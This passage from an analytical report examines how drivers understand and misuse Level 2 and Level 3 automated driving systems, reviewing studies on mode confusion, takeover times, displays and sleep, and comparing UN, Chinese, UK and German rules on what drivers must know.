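| Took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, Kim and colleagues give four drivers in their text and 15 in their table.

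Letting go of the wheel at Level 2 is more dangerous than the other mistakes. Drivers who hold the wheel at Level 3 only lose some of the benefit of automation, and the car did not let drivers start Level 3 in the wrong place. In two of the 11 cases of letting go at Level 2, drivers kept their hands hovering by the wheel, as if testing the system, but in the other nine they let go completely. They may have thought they were at Level 3, or not have realised that Level 2 required their hands on the wheel.

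The three drivers in the last row were confused only after their first takeover request, so they may have learned quickly. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. Regulation No. 157 forbids this after a handover. A driver who expects it could let go of the wheel when the car isn't steering.

### Were preconceptions to blame?

The same three researchers, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, analysed these drives again in *Mind Over Matter* (2025) to find out why the errors happened. They used a different classification and counted 64 errors. They compared the videos with what drivers said at the time and in interviews afterwards, and assigned each error to one main source.

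| Kind of error | Interface A | Interface B | Number of drivers | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission: failing to do what the car asked | 2 | 0 | 2 | Misunderstanding the system's purpose (2) |
| Commission: doing something wrong or unnecessary | 19 | 18 | 5 | Experience with other systems (12), expectations from media and other people (12), too much trust in the situation (11), misunderstanding the system's purpose (2) |
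| Mode confusion | 10 | 15 | 8 | Misunderstanding the system's purpose (24), experience with other systems (1) |

One driver wanted to use Level 3 in the city because of something they had read about automated cars. Another said, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere." The researchers had told both drivers the operating conditions before the drive. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers' preconceptions caused many of the errors and that a better interface alone cannot solve the problem.

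That conclusion is plausible, but the classification is weak evidence for it. All four possible sources concerned the driver's beliefs, so no error could have been attributed to an unclear display. Better evidence is that drivers made about as many errors with the clearer interface (33) as with the other one (31).

Even this comparison is uncertain. In the first analysis, attempts to switch on Level 3 in the wrong place fell from 16 with interface A to 3 with interface B. Novakazi and colleagues count such attempts as errors of commission, but their total for those errors hardly changed. Kim and colleagues do not attribute the fall to the interface, because they found no sign that either version explained the conditions better. They think drivers were learning by trial and error. Five drivers made all 37 errors of commission, so one persistent person could have changed the totals a lot. The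 count of five also suggests that the correct number of drivers in the first table is four, not 15.

### Showing the mode, the time left and the system's confidence

A mode indicator shows which level of automation is active. It matters most when the level changes without the driver intending it. In Kim and colleagues' *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers describe switching off the automation by accident when they put pressure on the wheel to show they were holding it. The paper also cites a road study in which drivers often noticed from the car's speed, not the dashboard, that cruise control had switched off, by which time the car had already failed to slow down.

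An indicator can also show what the driver has to do. At Level 2, people let go of the wheel less often with interface A than with interface B (4 times against 7). The large hand in interface A may explain the difference, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

A countdown shows how long the automation can continue. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the simulated car's spoken takeover request said that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. The experiment studied people waking from sleep and did not establish whether stating the time helped them.

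A car can begin a countdown much earlier if it knows where the permitted road ends, but the time remaining depends on traffic. An exit three kilometres away is nine minutes off at 20 km/h and three minutes off at 60 km/h, so a driver who plans to spend nine minutes finishing an email may lose up to six minutes if the queue clears. Showing the distance is more reliable but less useful to a driver deciding whether to start another email. Neither measure accounts for roadworks that are missing from the map.

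A confidence display shows how close the automation is to a limit. Monsaingeon and colleagues' cloud display improved drivers' knowledge but did not reliably improve their driving. However, they cite earlier experiments in which drivers took over faster with pulsing lights, changing colours or gradual scales. They also explain how a car could calculate such a warning from information it already has. On a bend of radius r, a car travelling at speed v has a sideways acceleration of v²/r. Suppose the automation can steer only up to 3 m/s². A bend with a radius of 250 metres would require 3.7 m/s² at 110 km/h but only 2.5 m/s² at 90 km/h. The car can therefore warn the driver before the bend, and slowing to 90 km/h would keep it within the limit.

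This works because the system has data on both the limit and how close the car is to it. If a sensor misidentifies a stopped lorry as a bridge, the calculation uses the wrong information and the display may show full confidence.

### Can a display reveal a silent failure?

Besides misreading the scene, a system can fail silently because it malfunctions or reaches a limit it cannot recognise (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*). A malfunction may also affect the system's ability to check itself.

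Drivers can anticipate some failures from clues on the road ahead. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 people to identify these predictable failures. The participants put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner for these than for unpredictable ones. For failures with no such clue, a display might help indirectly by showing what the car has detected. If every car and pedestrian ahead has a coloured box around it except one, the driver can see that the system has missed that one.

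Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a simulated Level 2 car. A head-up display projected information onto the view of the road for three of the four groups. One saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a third saw both. The fourth group saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half at night, so there were six drivers in each condition.

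Each driver met six silent failures, in which the car gave no takeover request. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Depending on the group, the hazard had no box, the green line ran straight through it, or both.

Drivers took over in 186 (85%) of the 218 failures in the summary of results, although six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288. Daylight and visibility mattered far more to whether they took over than the type of display, which had no significant direct effect. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher for a visible hazard than for a hidden one.

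The displays did affect what drivers reported about themselves:

| Display | Situation awareness compared with no display | Trust compared with no display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detected objects | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and trust ratings 45.7. The increase in trust is worrying because every driver who saw the planned path had watched it lead into hazards.

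Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by improving awareness. In a separate analysis, having the boxes raised awareness by 0.840 units, and each unit of awareness raised the model's measure of takeover success by 0.512. The resulting indirect effect, the product of the two, was 0.43 and statistically significant. But drivers rated their awareness after each failure, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might have felt more aware because of that success. They also report lower awareness at night in their results but higher awareness at night in their discussion.

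The experiment could have missed a real benefit, because it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. Its results may also overstate how well drivers coped. Any sufficient movement of the wheel or brake before the collision counted as a successful takeover. The simulator then skipped the rest of the scene, so a driver who swerved into oncoming traffic would still have been counted as successful. The average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened.

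### Drivers who are looking elsewhere

The drivers in that experiment were supposed to be watching the road. To notice a missing box, a driver has to see both the pedestrian and the display, and a Level 3 driver who is reading may see neither. A box around every detected car could therefore help a Level 2 driver, who is supervising, but be almost useless to a Level 3 driver.

Drivers supervising an automated car have little time to respond to a failure, even when they are watching. Mole and colleagues report that drivers in laboratory experiments can respond to a silent steering failure within one or two seconds if the danger is obvious. In their own experiment, drivers took longer to respond when a simulated car drifted out of its path on a bend more slowly. The resulting model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

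Mole and colleagues point out that a visual warning effectively becomes a silent failure if the driver is looking elsewhere. The drivers in *Adaptive automation* had this problem with an ordinary mode indicator, a status bar on the dashboard. While changing a CD, they had difficulty telling from the bar whether the automation had taken control.

Sound can reach a driver who is reading a book, and a spoken message can also give the reason for a takeover request. But Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers missed an unintended deactivation even though the car gave both a visual signal and a sound. Screens can also fail, and *Under pressure* treats such a failure as silent when the car does not report it.

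### Does acknowledging a message show understanding?

A car could ask the driver to press "OK" after a message such as "Automation ends at roadworks in 2 km". The press is evidence that somebody was awake and able to reach the screen, which is useful for checking availability. It is poor evidence that the driver understood the message, because pressing the button is also the quickest way to remove it. Suppose half of drivers understand the message, and 98% of them press "OK", as do 95% of those who don't understand it. A press then raises the probability that a driver understood from 50% to only about 51%.

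In the Gothenburg drives, two drivers responded to a takeover request by putting their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would return control to them. They thought the car was warning them about the position of their hands. A touch sensor would have recorded a prompt response, even though the drivers didn't realise they had to drive. In a car that follows Regulation No. 157, taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road would have switched off the automation, so these drivers could have been in full control without knowing it.

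A more demanding response, such as keeping the driver's eyes on the road, doesn't guarantee understanding either. In the test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But when the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the threat but did not understand that they needed to act.

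The car could ask a question instead, such as whether the automation will end because of roadworks, rain or an exit. If half of drivers understand and always answer correctly, and the rest guess among the three options, a correct answer raises the probability that a driver understands from 50% to 75%. But a driver can answer correctly by repeating a word from the screen, without knowing what to do at the roadworks. The question also takes time to read, so the car could ask it safely only well before a planned handover. In an emergency, answering would delay braking or steering.

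## Can drivers stay aware of the limits while doing something else?

The researchers behind L3Pilot's *User Acceptance Survey* told respondents that they could write emails or watch videos while a Level 3 system was on, but that the car might ask them to resume control at any time. L3Pilot was a European Union project that tested Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A driver can rely on its description only if the car always knows when to ask. The conflict between awareness and freedom comes down to a short argument:

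1. The car cannot detect all its limits.
2. Someone must therefore watch for the ones it misses.
3. A person who is watching the road cannot do much else.
4. So either the car detects its limits in time, or it is unsafe to let the driver look away.

### Does someone have to watch the road?

The car will almost certainly fail to detect some of its limits. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites a hazard analysis of automated lane keeping that found 87 potentially unsafe control actions, with causes including software faults, sensor limitations and drivers who rely too much on the system. Such an analysis lists what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does, and human drivers miss things too.

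A car that sometimes fails silently doesn't necessarily need a watching driver, because watching prevents only some crashes. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, 28% of drivers crashed into an obstacle while looking at it. Suppose that watching drivers prevent 72% of the crashes that silent failures would otherwise cause, and that reading drivers prevent none. Letting drivers read would then multiply these crashes by 1/0.28, or about 3.6, and a carmaker could offset this by making silent failures 3.6 times rarer. The figure is only illustrative, since the researchers staged the obstacles. But a Level 3 car could miss some limits and still be as safe with a reading driver as a Level 2 car is with a watching one, provided it missed far fewer than the Level 2 car.

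Drivers of ordinary cars can listen to podcasts or talk to passengers while watching the road. Reading takes a driver's eyes off the road, and glancing up between paragraphs may not be enough to spot a hazard in time. Suppose a stopped lorry that the car has missed is visible for six seconds before the collision, and the driver needs the last two to brake or steer. A driver who glances up once a minute has a 4 in 60 chance, about 7%, of seeing it in time. Glancing up every ten seconds raises the chance to 40% but makes it hard to follow a page of text.

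The argument therefore holds, to a degree, for activities that take the driver's eyes off the road, including the emails and videos in L3Pilot's description. During those activities the car has to detect nearly all its limits itself, and the driver's role begins with the takeover request.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two common ways of measuring takeover time. Some researchers stop timing when the driver touches the controls, for example by putting a hand on the wheel or pressing a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, since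 the time drivers take to reach the controls varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

Researchers cannot tell from either measure whether the driver has understood the scene. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024) in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 540 metres in that time. Looking at the road is also only a rough sign that a driver understands the scene.

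In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when they had no device in their hands, and when a sound or vibration accompanied the visual signal. Age had no consistent effect. The meta-analysis predates the sale of Drive Pilot, but researchers, including Liang and colleagues in their 2026 review, still rely on it.

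An average takeover time below three seconds is well within the ten-second wait in Regulation No. 157. But Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the average, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for them. Drivers can also take over quickly but badly. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had more time generally took over later and performed better.

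### Eyes, hands and thoughts

An activity can occupy the driver's eyes, hands or thoughts. A hands-free call mostly occupies the thoughts, a film on the dashboard occupies the eyes as well, and typing a message on a phone occupies all three. Liang and colleagues' review includes results from a 2016 experiment in which Körber and colleagues gave drivers seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h. The table shows the mean takeover times in seconds.

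| Traffic | Younger drivers, no activity | Younger drivers, phone call | Older drivers, no activity | Older drivers, phone call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

The phone call delayed drivers by about 0.15 seconds on average, while going from light to heavy traffic delayed them by more than 0.9 seconds. Standard deviations ranged from about 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, so the effect of the phone call is small compared with the differences between individuals, while the effect of traffic is closer to their size. A driver in heavy traffic may take longer because there is more to check before steering, in which case the delay is sensible.

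Yoon and colleagues (2019), whose results are also in the review, tested seven combinations of visual, sound and vibration signals. With each combination, drivers on the phone took over later than drivers watching a video, by about 0.2 seconds on average. This would be odd if looking away from the road were the only cause of delay. If the drivers were holding the phone, they had to put it down first, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding about handheld devices.

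Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, looked at the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times in a simulator, in three densities of traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and during three versions of a memory task. In the task, a blue box changed position repeatedly. In the harder versions, drivers pressed a button whenever the box returned to its position one or two steps earlier. Drivers used their eyes and a finger in every version, so the versions differed mainly in how much they loaded memory. The takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it.

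The researchers used questionnaires and eye tracking to measure situation awareness and spare capacity, which is the driver's capability minus the demands of the situation. They tested how well each predicted the takeover, alongside characteristics such as age and driving experience. In the 466 takeovers they could analyse, drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner, especially when the response was reflexive. Spare capacity had more influence on the quality of the takeover, including the car's path. A driver thinking about a difficult email might therefore take the wheel promptly but change lanes badly.

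The evidence on quality is less firm than the evidence on speed, because drivers rated their own capability after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. The automation had also been on for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request, too short a time for anyone to become absorbed in something else. The memory task is a reasonable substitute for mental effort, but it is weak evidence about the effects of holding a phone or following a film's plot.

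### Driving examiners who kept watching

The Dutch licensing authority, CBR, needs to know what skills to expect from people who use Level 3 systems. Bazilinskyy and colleagues therefore asked eight of its senior assessors, who train new examiners, to try a simulated Level 3 system on Dutch roads in November 2024. Each assessor sat in the back of a modified Renault Espace, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and a live view of the road on a screen. A hidden professional driver controlled the car. The information sheet described the car as a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, so some assessors may have realised that a person was driving.

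The drivers could switch the system on in traffic jams below 60 km/h, and the researchers told them that they could then take their eyes off the road. With few exceptions, such as one driver who briefly checked his phone, they kept watching the traffic and checking the mirrors. One said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work." They also took back control 43 times without a request from the car, often because it left a large gap or drove so slowly that it might annoy the people behind.

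An ordinary driver might have watched the road too, given how often the system interrupted. Over eight drives totalling about 9.7 hours, the assessors received 84 separate takeover requests, or about one every seven minutes, not counting four that escalated from a gentler warning. That leaves little time to watch a film without interruption. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that continuous attention may take less effort than repeatedly switching between the road and something else.

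The assessors also had to describe their thoughts aloud throughout, which would have kept their minds on the traffic. Their profession mattered too. One called his alertness an occupational habit, and another said ordinary drivers would probably check the mirrors less often. The experimenters influenced the number of unprompted takeovers, because two of the four experimenters tended to let a situation such as a growing gap develop until the assessor stepped in.

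Many of the assessors wanted to know the reason for a takeover request. When they saw no hazard, they searched for one, and one assessor wondered what he was doing wrong. The experimenters could issue requests at random, so sometimes there was no cause to find. In a real car, knowing the reason helps the driver decide where to look first.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that candidates should prove they can actively supervise the system before they are allowed to use one that lets them disengage. They compare this with pilots, who master manual flight before they learn to manage advanced autopilots. The proposal makes sense for basic skills such as checking the mirrors during a takeover. But a Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, and a candidate who watches the road for part of it, beside an examiner, may behave differently on their fiftieth commute.

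### Ordinary users after six drives

People often change their behaviour once they are used to a new safety feature or technology. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. *Driving simulator study on long-term effects on user acceptance and behavioural adaptation* (Wörle, 2021) defines it as behaviour that may follow a change to the road, the vehicle or its users and that whoever made the change did not intend.

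L3Pilot studied this question in a simulator with 30 users of a Level 3 motorway system. Each completed six drives of 30 to 90 minutes and could do other things while the car drove. They received two to five takeover requests per drive and had 15 seconds to take over each time. Metz and four co-authors report that trust and the time spent on other activities had already risen by the fourth session (paper reprinted in Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues' *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, 2020). Drivers paid less attention to the road as they gained experience, but their reactions to takeover requests did not change.

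In *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, Wörle and Metz grouped drivers, apparently the same ones, by whether they would ever sleep while using such a system in their own car. The table shows the median for each group.

| | First drive | Sixth drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on other activities, drivers who would never sleep | 62% | 87% |
| Time on other activities, drivers who might sleep | 89% | 93% |
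| Time looking at the windscreen, drivers who would never sleep | 34% | 20% |
| Time looking at the windscreen, drivers who might sleep | 19% | 11% |

Even the cautious group soon spent most of the drive doing something else. Electrodes recorded sleep in 14 of the 30 drivers during two monotonous drives, although Wörle and Metz had not expected anyone to sleep at Level 3. One of these drives began at 6 a.m., after participants had been allowed at most four hours' sleep. On that drive, 25 of the 86 takeover requests came while the driver was asleep.

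After the first drive, 22 of the 29 participants who answered the question correctly said that they were not allowed to sleep. Of the 17 who said they might sleep anyway, 11 knew it was forbidden. More instruction might have helped the other six, who were wrong or unsure, but it would have given those 11 no new information. In interviews, several people said they would sleep only after gaining experience with the system, for instance if it had never issued a takeover request on a particular route.

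The sleepers took over better than one might expect. When heavy rain ended the automation, observers recorded errors in 4 of 11 takeovers by drivers who might sleep and had just been asleep, compared with 7 of 10 by drivers who would never sleep and were awake. Wörle and Metz warn against concluding that some people can safely sleep. They had deliberately made the takeovers undemanding, and in their earlier experiments, drivers who woke from stable sleep performed considerably worse. People may also be more willing to nap in a simulator, where they cannot be hurt.

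L3Pilot also studied repeated use outside the simulator. *Long-Term User Acceptance and Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Zerbe, 2021) describes a Wizard-of-Oz study in real traffic. The imitation Level 3 system drove at 130 km/h but did not cover roadworks, slip roads or poor visibility. *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues) summarises that study, the simulator study and a pilot on the road. Overall, drivers got used to the systems, came to trust them and rated them positively.

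These findings make it unlikely that ordinary users would keep watching the road as the assessors did. But the simulator study covers only the beginning of ownership. Metz and her co-authors describe one account in which learning a new system takes three to four weeks, developing trust takes up to six months, and later adjustments take as long as two years. For Level 2, Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2024) in which new users, as they gained experience, reported doing other things more and feeling less uncomfortable about not monitoring the car closely. If that happens in a car that requires supervision, it will probably also happen in one that doesn't.

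Experience may still improve the takeover itself. In two 2023 road experiments, one by Dillmann and colleagues and one by Rydström and colleagues, drivers responded faster as they took more rides. A practised user may therefore know less about the traffic when the request comes but reach for the wheel sooner.

### What the compromises cost the driver

Carmakers and regulators can let drivers look away from the road but limit what they do instead. Regulation No. 157 already requires the car to suspend whatever is on its own displays when it issues a takeover request. A stricter rule could allow only activities on those displays. This would keep the driver's hands free and let the request appear on the screen the driver is watching, but it would rule out books, laptops and any phone app that the car cannot show. When the screen switches off, drivers also stop looking at it sooner than they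 stop thinking about what was on it. Someone who was halfway through writing a difficult reply may still be composing it while changing lanes.

A ban on sleep rules out what some drivers would most like to do while the car drives. One person Wörle and Metz interviewed looked forward to napping in the car because there were children at home. So many of those willing to sleep already knew the rule that a camera is also needed to enforce it. The ban works badly alongside a ban on other activities, because Wörle and Metz cite research in which such activities helped to prevent drowsiness during automated driving. Watching a film may therefore keep a driver more available than watching the car in front for an hour.

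Longer time budgets give drivers a chance to look around before they act. In a 2023 experiment by Shahini and colleagues, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, increasing the budget from five to ten seconds raised the average takeover time from 2.05 to 2.60 seconds, which left most of the extra time for dealing with the situation. Researchers have recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate that these leave drivers an average of six seconds after taking over.

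The time budget can also be too long. If nothing seems to be wrong, drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. In an experiment by Yin and Pan (2020), older people preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. But a car at 130 km/h covers 1.6 kilometres in 45 seconds, more than ten times the required detection range of 150 metres, so it could give that much warning of a motorway exit on its map but not of a fallen load. Longer warnings also leave drivers less time for other things. With a request every seven minutes, as in the Dutch experiment, an extra 30 seconds each time would take away about 7% of that time.

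The car could also prompt the driver to look up every few minutes. This would break their concentration and do little about silent failures, since a driver who looks up even once a minute would usually miss the stopped lorry. The prompts might give the driver a rough idea of the traffic and would probably reveal someone who was falling asleep. A single prompt shortly before a planned handover would provide most of the benefit with far fewer interruptions.

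### Knowledge that works without watching

Some knowledge is still useful to a driver who is looking away, including knowing when to switch the system on. The car checks its operating conditions, but the driver has to consider her own condition and plans. If she has slept only four hours, she will be poor at taking over on any road. If her exit is three minutes away, she won't have time for a long email.

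The driver also needs to know that a takeover request means she will soon have to do all the driving, with no Level 2 assistance to keep the car in its lane. She may not be able to see the reason for the request. In most cases she has time to check the mirrors before changing lanes, and can slow down while she works out what is wrong. Two of the drivers in Gothenburg thought the request was only about where their hands were, and a list of the system's limits would not have corrected that.

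Finally, the driver has to know what she must notice without a takeover request. In one of SAE International's examples, a tie rod (part of the steering) breaks and the car pulls to the left. The Dutch assessors had to notice their exit coming up and take over, because their simulated system stayed on the main carriageway. A driver can notice both without watching the road, by feeling the car pull or hearing the navigation. She should not be expected to notice anything that requires watching the road, because watching for it would be a Level 2 driver's job.

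## What does the law require drivers to know, and who must make sure of it?

A fallback user can safely look away from the road only if she knows what a takeover request means and what she must notice without one. Lawmakers can try to ensure this through four kinds of duty. A duty to inform requires the carmaker to tell drivers about the system's limits, for instance in a manual or on the dashboard. A duty to instruct requires someone to teach drivers about those limits before they use the system, perhaps with a video or a supervised drive. A duty to monitor requires the car to check the driver's state while the system is driving. A duty to verify understanding would require someone to check whether the driver understands the limits, and to withhold the system from anyone who doesn't.

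Duties to inform and to monitor are common, while duties to instruct are rarer. None of the rules in the table is known to require anyone to verify an individual driver's understanding.

| Rule | Inform | Instruct | Monitor | Verify understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation No. 171 (Level 2) | Yes | Carmaker supplies educational materials | Yes, the driver's engagement | No |
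| UN Regulation No. 185 (Level 3 and above, not yet in force) | Yes | None reported | Yes, whether the user is awake and correctly seated | None reported |
| China's GB 44721-2026 (Levels 3 and 4) | Yes, including limits and changes of role | None reported | Yes, the driver's ability to take over | None reported |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, through takeover requests | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | No |
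| Germany's Road Traffic Act | Yes, through takeover requests and warnings of improper use | No | No, but UN Regulation No. 157 does | No |

Tesla's quiz comes closer than any of these, but it is for a Level 2 system, and neither of its two questions is about the system's limits.

### Level 2: the driver stays responsible

Under United Nations Regulation No. 171, the driver always remains responsible. According to the regulation, only systems at Level 3 or above may let the driver disengage, because only they can handle every situation that can reasonably be expected within their operating conditions. A Level 2 system may start a manoeuvre such as a lane change by itself, but the driver is still responsible for it.

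The regulation's introduction says that safe use depends on the driver understanding what the system can do. Beyond its own rules, it suggests improving driver education and reassessing drivers. It also suggests a common standard for displays, signals and ways of overriding the system, so that drivers could switch makes without relearning them.

Requiring drivers to be reassessed would come close to a duty to verify what they know, but the regulation isn't intended to impose requirements on drivers. It applies to the company seeking approval. It can require that company to produce educational materials, but can't make anyone read them. Licensing law does apply to drivers, but an ordinary driving test doesn't cover the limits of the particular system a driver may buy ten years later, so neither body of law ensures that drivers know those limits.

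Monitoring does not fill the gap. The regulation defines disengagement as the system's finding that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely, which would include a driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else. But the introduction states that current monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered. The introduction also asks carmakers not to advertise these systems in terms that national authorities have judged misleading, which removes one source of false beliefs.

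### Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a formal notice dated 30 July. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months of the notice. That deadline is about 30 January 2027, so in late 2026 a carmaker cannot yet obtain approval under the regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* was therefore wrong about Regulation No. 185 when it reported that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month.

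A companion regulation, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, sets largely parallel requirements for countries that do not use the UN's approval system, such as the United States. Most of the public comment on the drafts concerns this version. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, carmakers must describe the operating conditions in detail, including geography, road type, weather, lighting and traffic. When a user tries to switch the system on, the car must immediately show whether the attempt succeeded. That feedback could have helped the Gothenburg drivers who tried to start Level 3 in the wrong place, although a failure indication alone does not explain what was wrong.

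The draft also requires the car to check continuously that the fallback user is awake and correctly seated, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers. These checks do not cover what the user knows about the car's limits.

Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car would continuously present enough information for the user to take over, for example through ambient lighting, indicator symbols or a change in the dashboard's colour. A blue dashboard can remind the user that the car is driving, which should reduce mode confusion, but it doesn't show that the system stops working at roadworks.

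Under another proposal, a car with a fallback user could hand over control when a police officer or other road safety agent gives an instruction, such as to pull over or avoid a road. A driver might therefore get a request to take over on a clear, dry motorway with no visible hazard.

The guidance asks carmakers to test people, though not every buyer. Participants in user tests should reflect the behaviour, skills and characteristics of those likely to use the system, and should not all be engineers. The guidance encourages carmakers to provide calculations that explain the number of participants. A separate proposal, on tests of the fallback response, removed its references to user numbers and statistical methods. Carmakers therefore have considerable freedom over the size of their trials, and even a perfect result from a small trial would be weak evidence that nearly all drivers can cope.

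This guidance creates no new obligations, and it may come after the regulation it explains. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible working party has sent it to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027.

The rules could also change what users need to know about the controls. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) cites, as an example of a safeguard against misuse, disabling the manual controls while the system is active. This would prevent a knee or a dropped laptop from ending the automation. But if a carmaker did this in a car with a fallback user, a driver who noticed a failure the system had not reported might press the brake pedal to no effect, so she would need to know the proper way to take over.

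Regulation No. 157 forbids transitions from automated driving to driver assistance after a handover. The working group on the new rules has listed these transitions among the provisions to amend or improve. It expects to deliver final drafts of its amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the amendments allowed such a transition, a driver who took back the wheel might share the driving with the car and would have to know which tasks were hers.

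### China names the limits explicitly

China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

Of the rules in the table, the one reported in 蔺 (2026), *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, sets the clearest duty to inform. Carmakers must tell users the level of automation, what the system can and cannot do, how it controls the car, and how the user's role changes. Besides the manual, they can use their websites and the car's display. A Level 3 car must also monitor the driver's ability to take over.

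Including role changes is sensible, but the reported duty towards people is still only to inform them. A carmaker could comply by putting an accurate page about roadworks on its website, even if few owners ever opened it.

The safety standard relies more on the car. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that an automated system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, and must pose no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. If the fallback user does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The fallback user must still be able to intervene throughout the manoeuvre.

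GB 44721 does not apply to Level 2, so it does not protect someone like the novice in Jiangxi who borrowed a friend's car.

### The UK and Germany expect different things of a reader

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the fallback user a "user-in-charge", meaning a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. While the feature drives, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car is driven, but keeps other duties, such as insuring the car.

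A car counts as travelling autonomously under the Act only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A carmaker therefore can't rely on the user to notice that it has started to rain. The user is still expected to respond to a request to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. The Act requires that she can perceive the request and has enough time to prepare. The car must continue to drive safely and legally in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond.

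Regulations will set much of the detail, and the government has aimed to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, already provides for an official list of cars that can drive themselves. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires a carmaker that wants a Level 3 car listed to provide evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the carmaker has tested the system sufficiently in Britain. The carmaker must also explain how to download the recorded data. If it adds the feature to existing cars through a software update, it must explain how it will tell owners to update the registration record and inform their insurer. The agency's requirements do not include explaining how the carmaker will tell owners where the system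 fails.

German law requires more of the driver. Section 1b of the Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls while a Level 3 system drives, provided they remain alert enough to take over. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them to. They must also do so when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

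This second duty has no equivalent in the British scheme, and it depends on the driver knowing the system's limits. Heavy rain is obvious, for example, but a driver who doesn't know that it is outside the operating conditions may keep reading her novel. The Act requires the carmaker to supply a description of the system and the car to warn of use that contradicts it, but nobody has to check that the driver has read the description. She may first learn in court that she was supposed to know about the rain.

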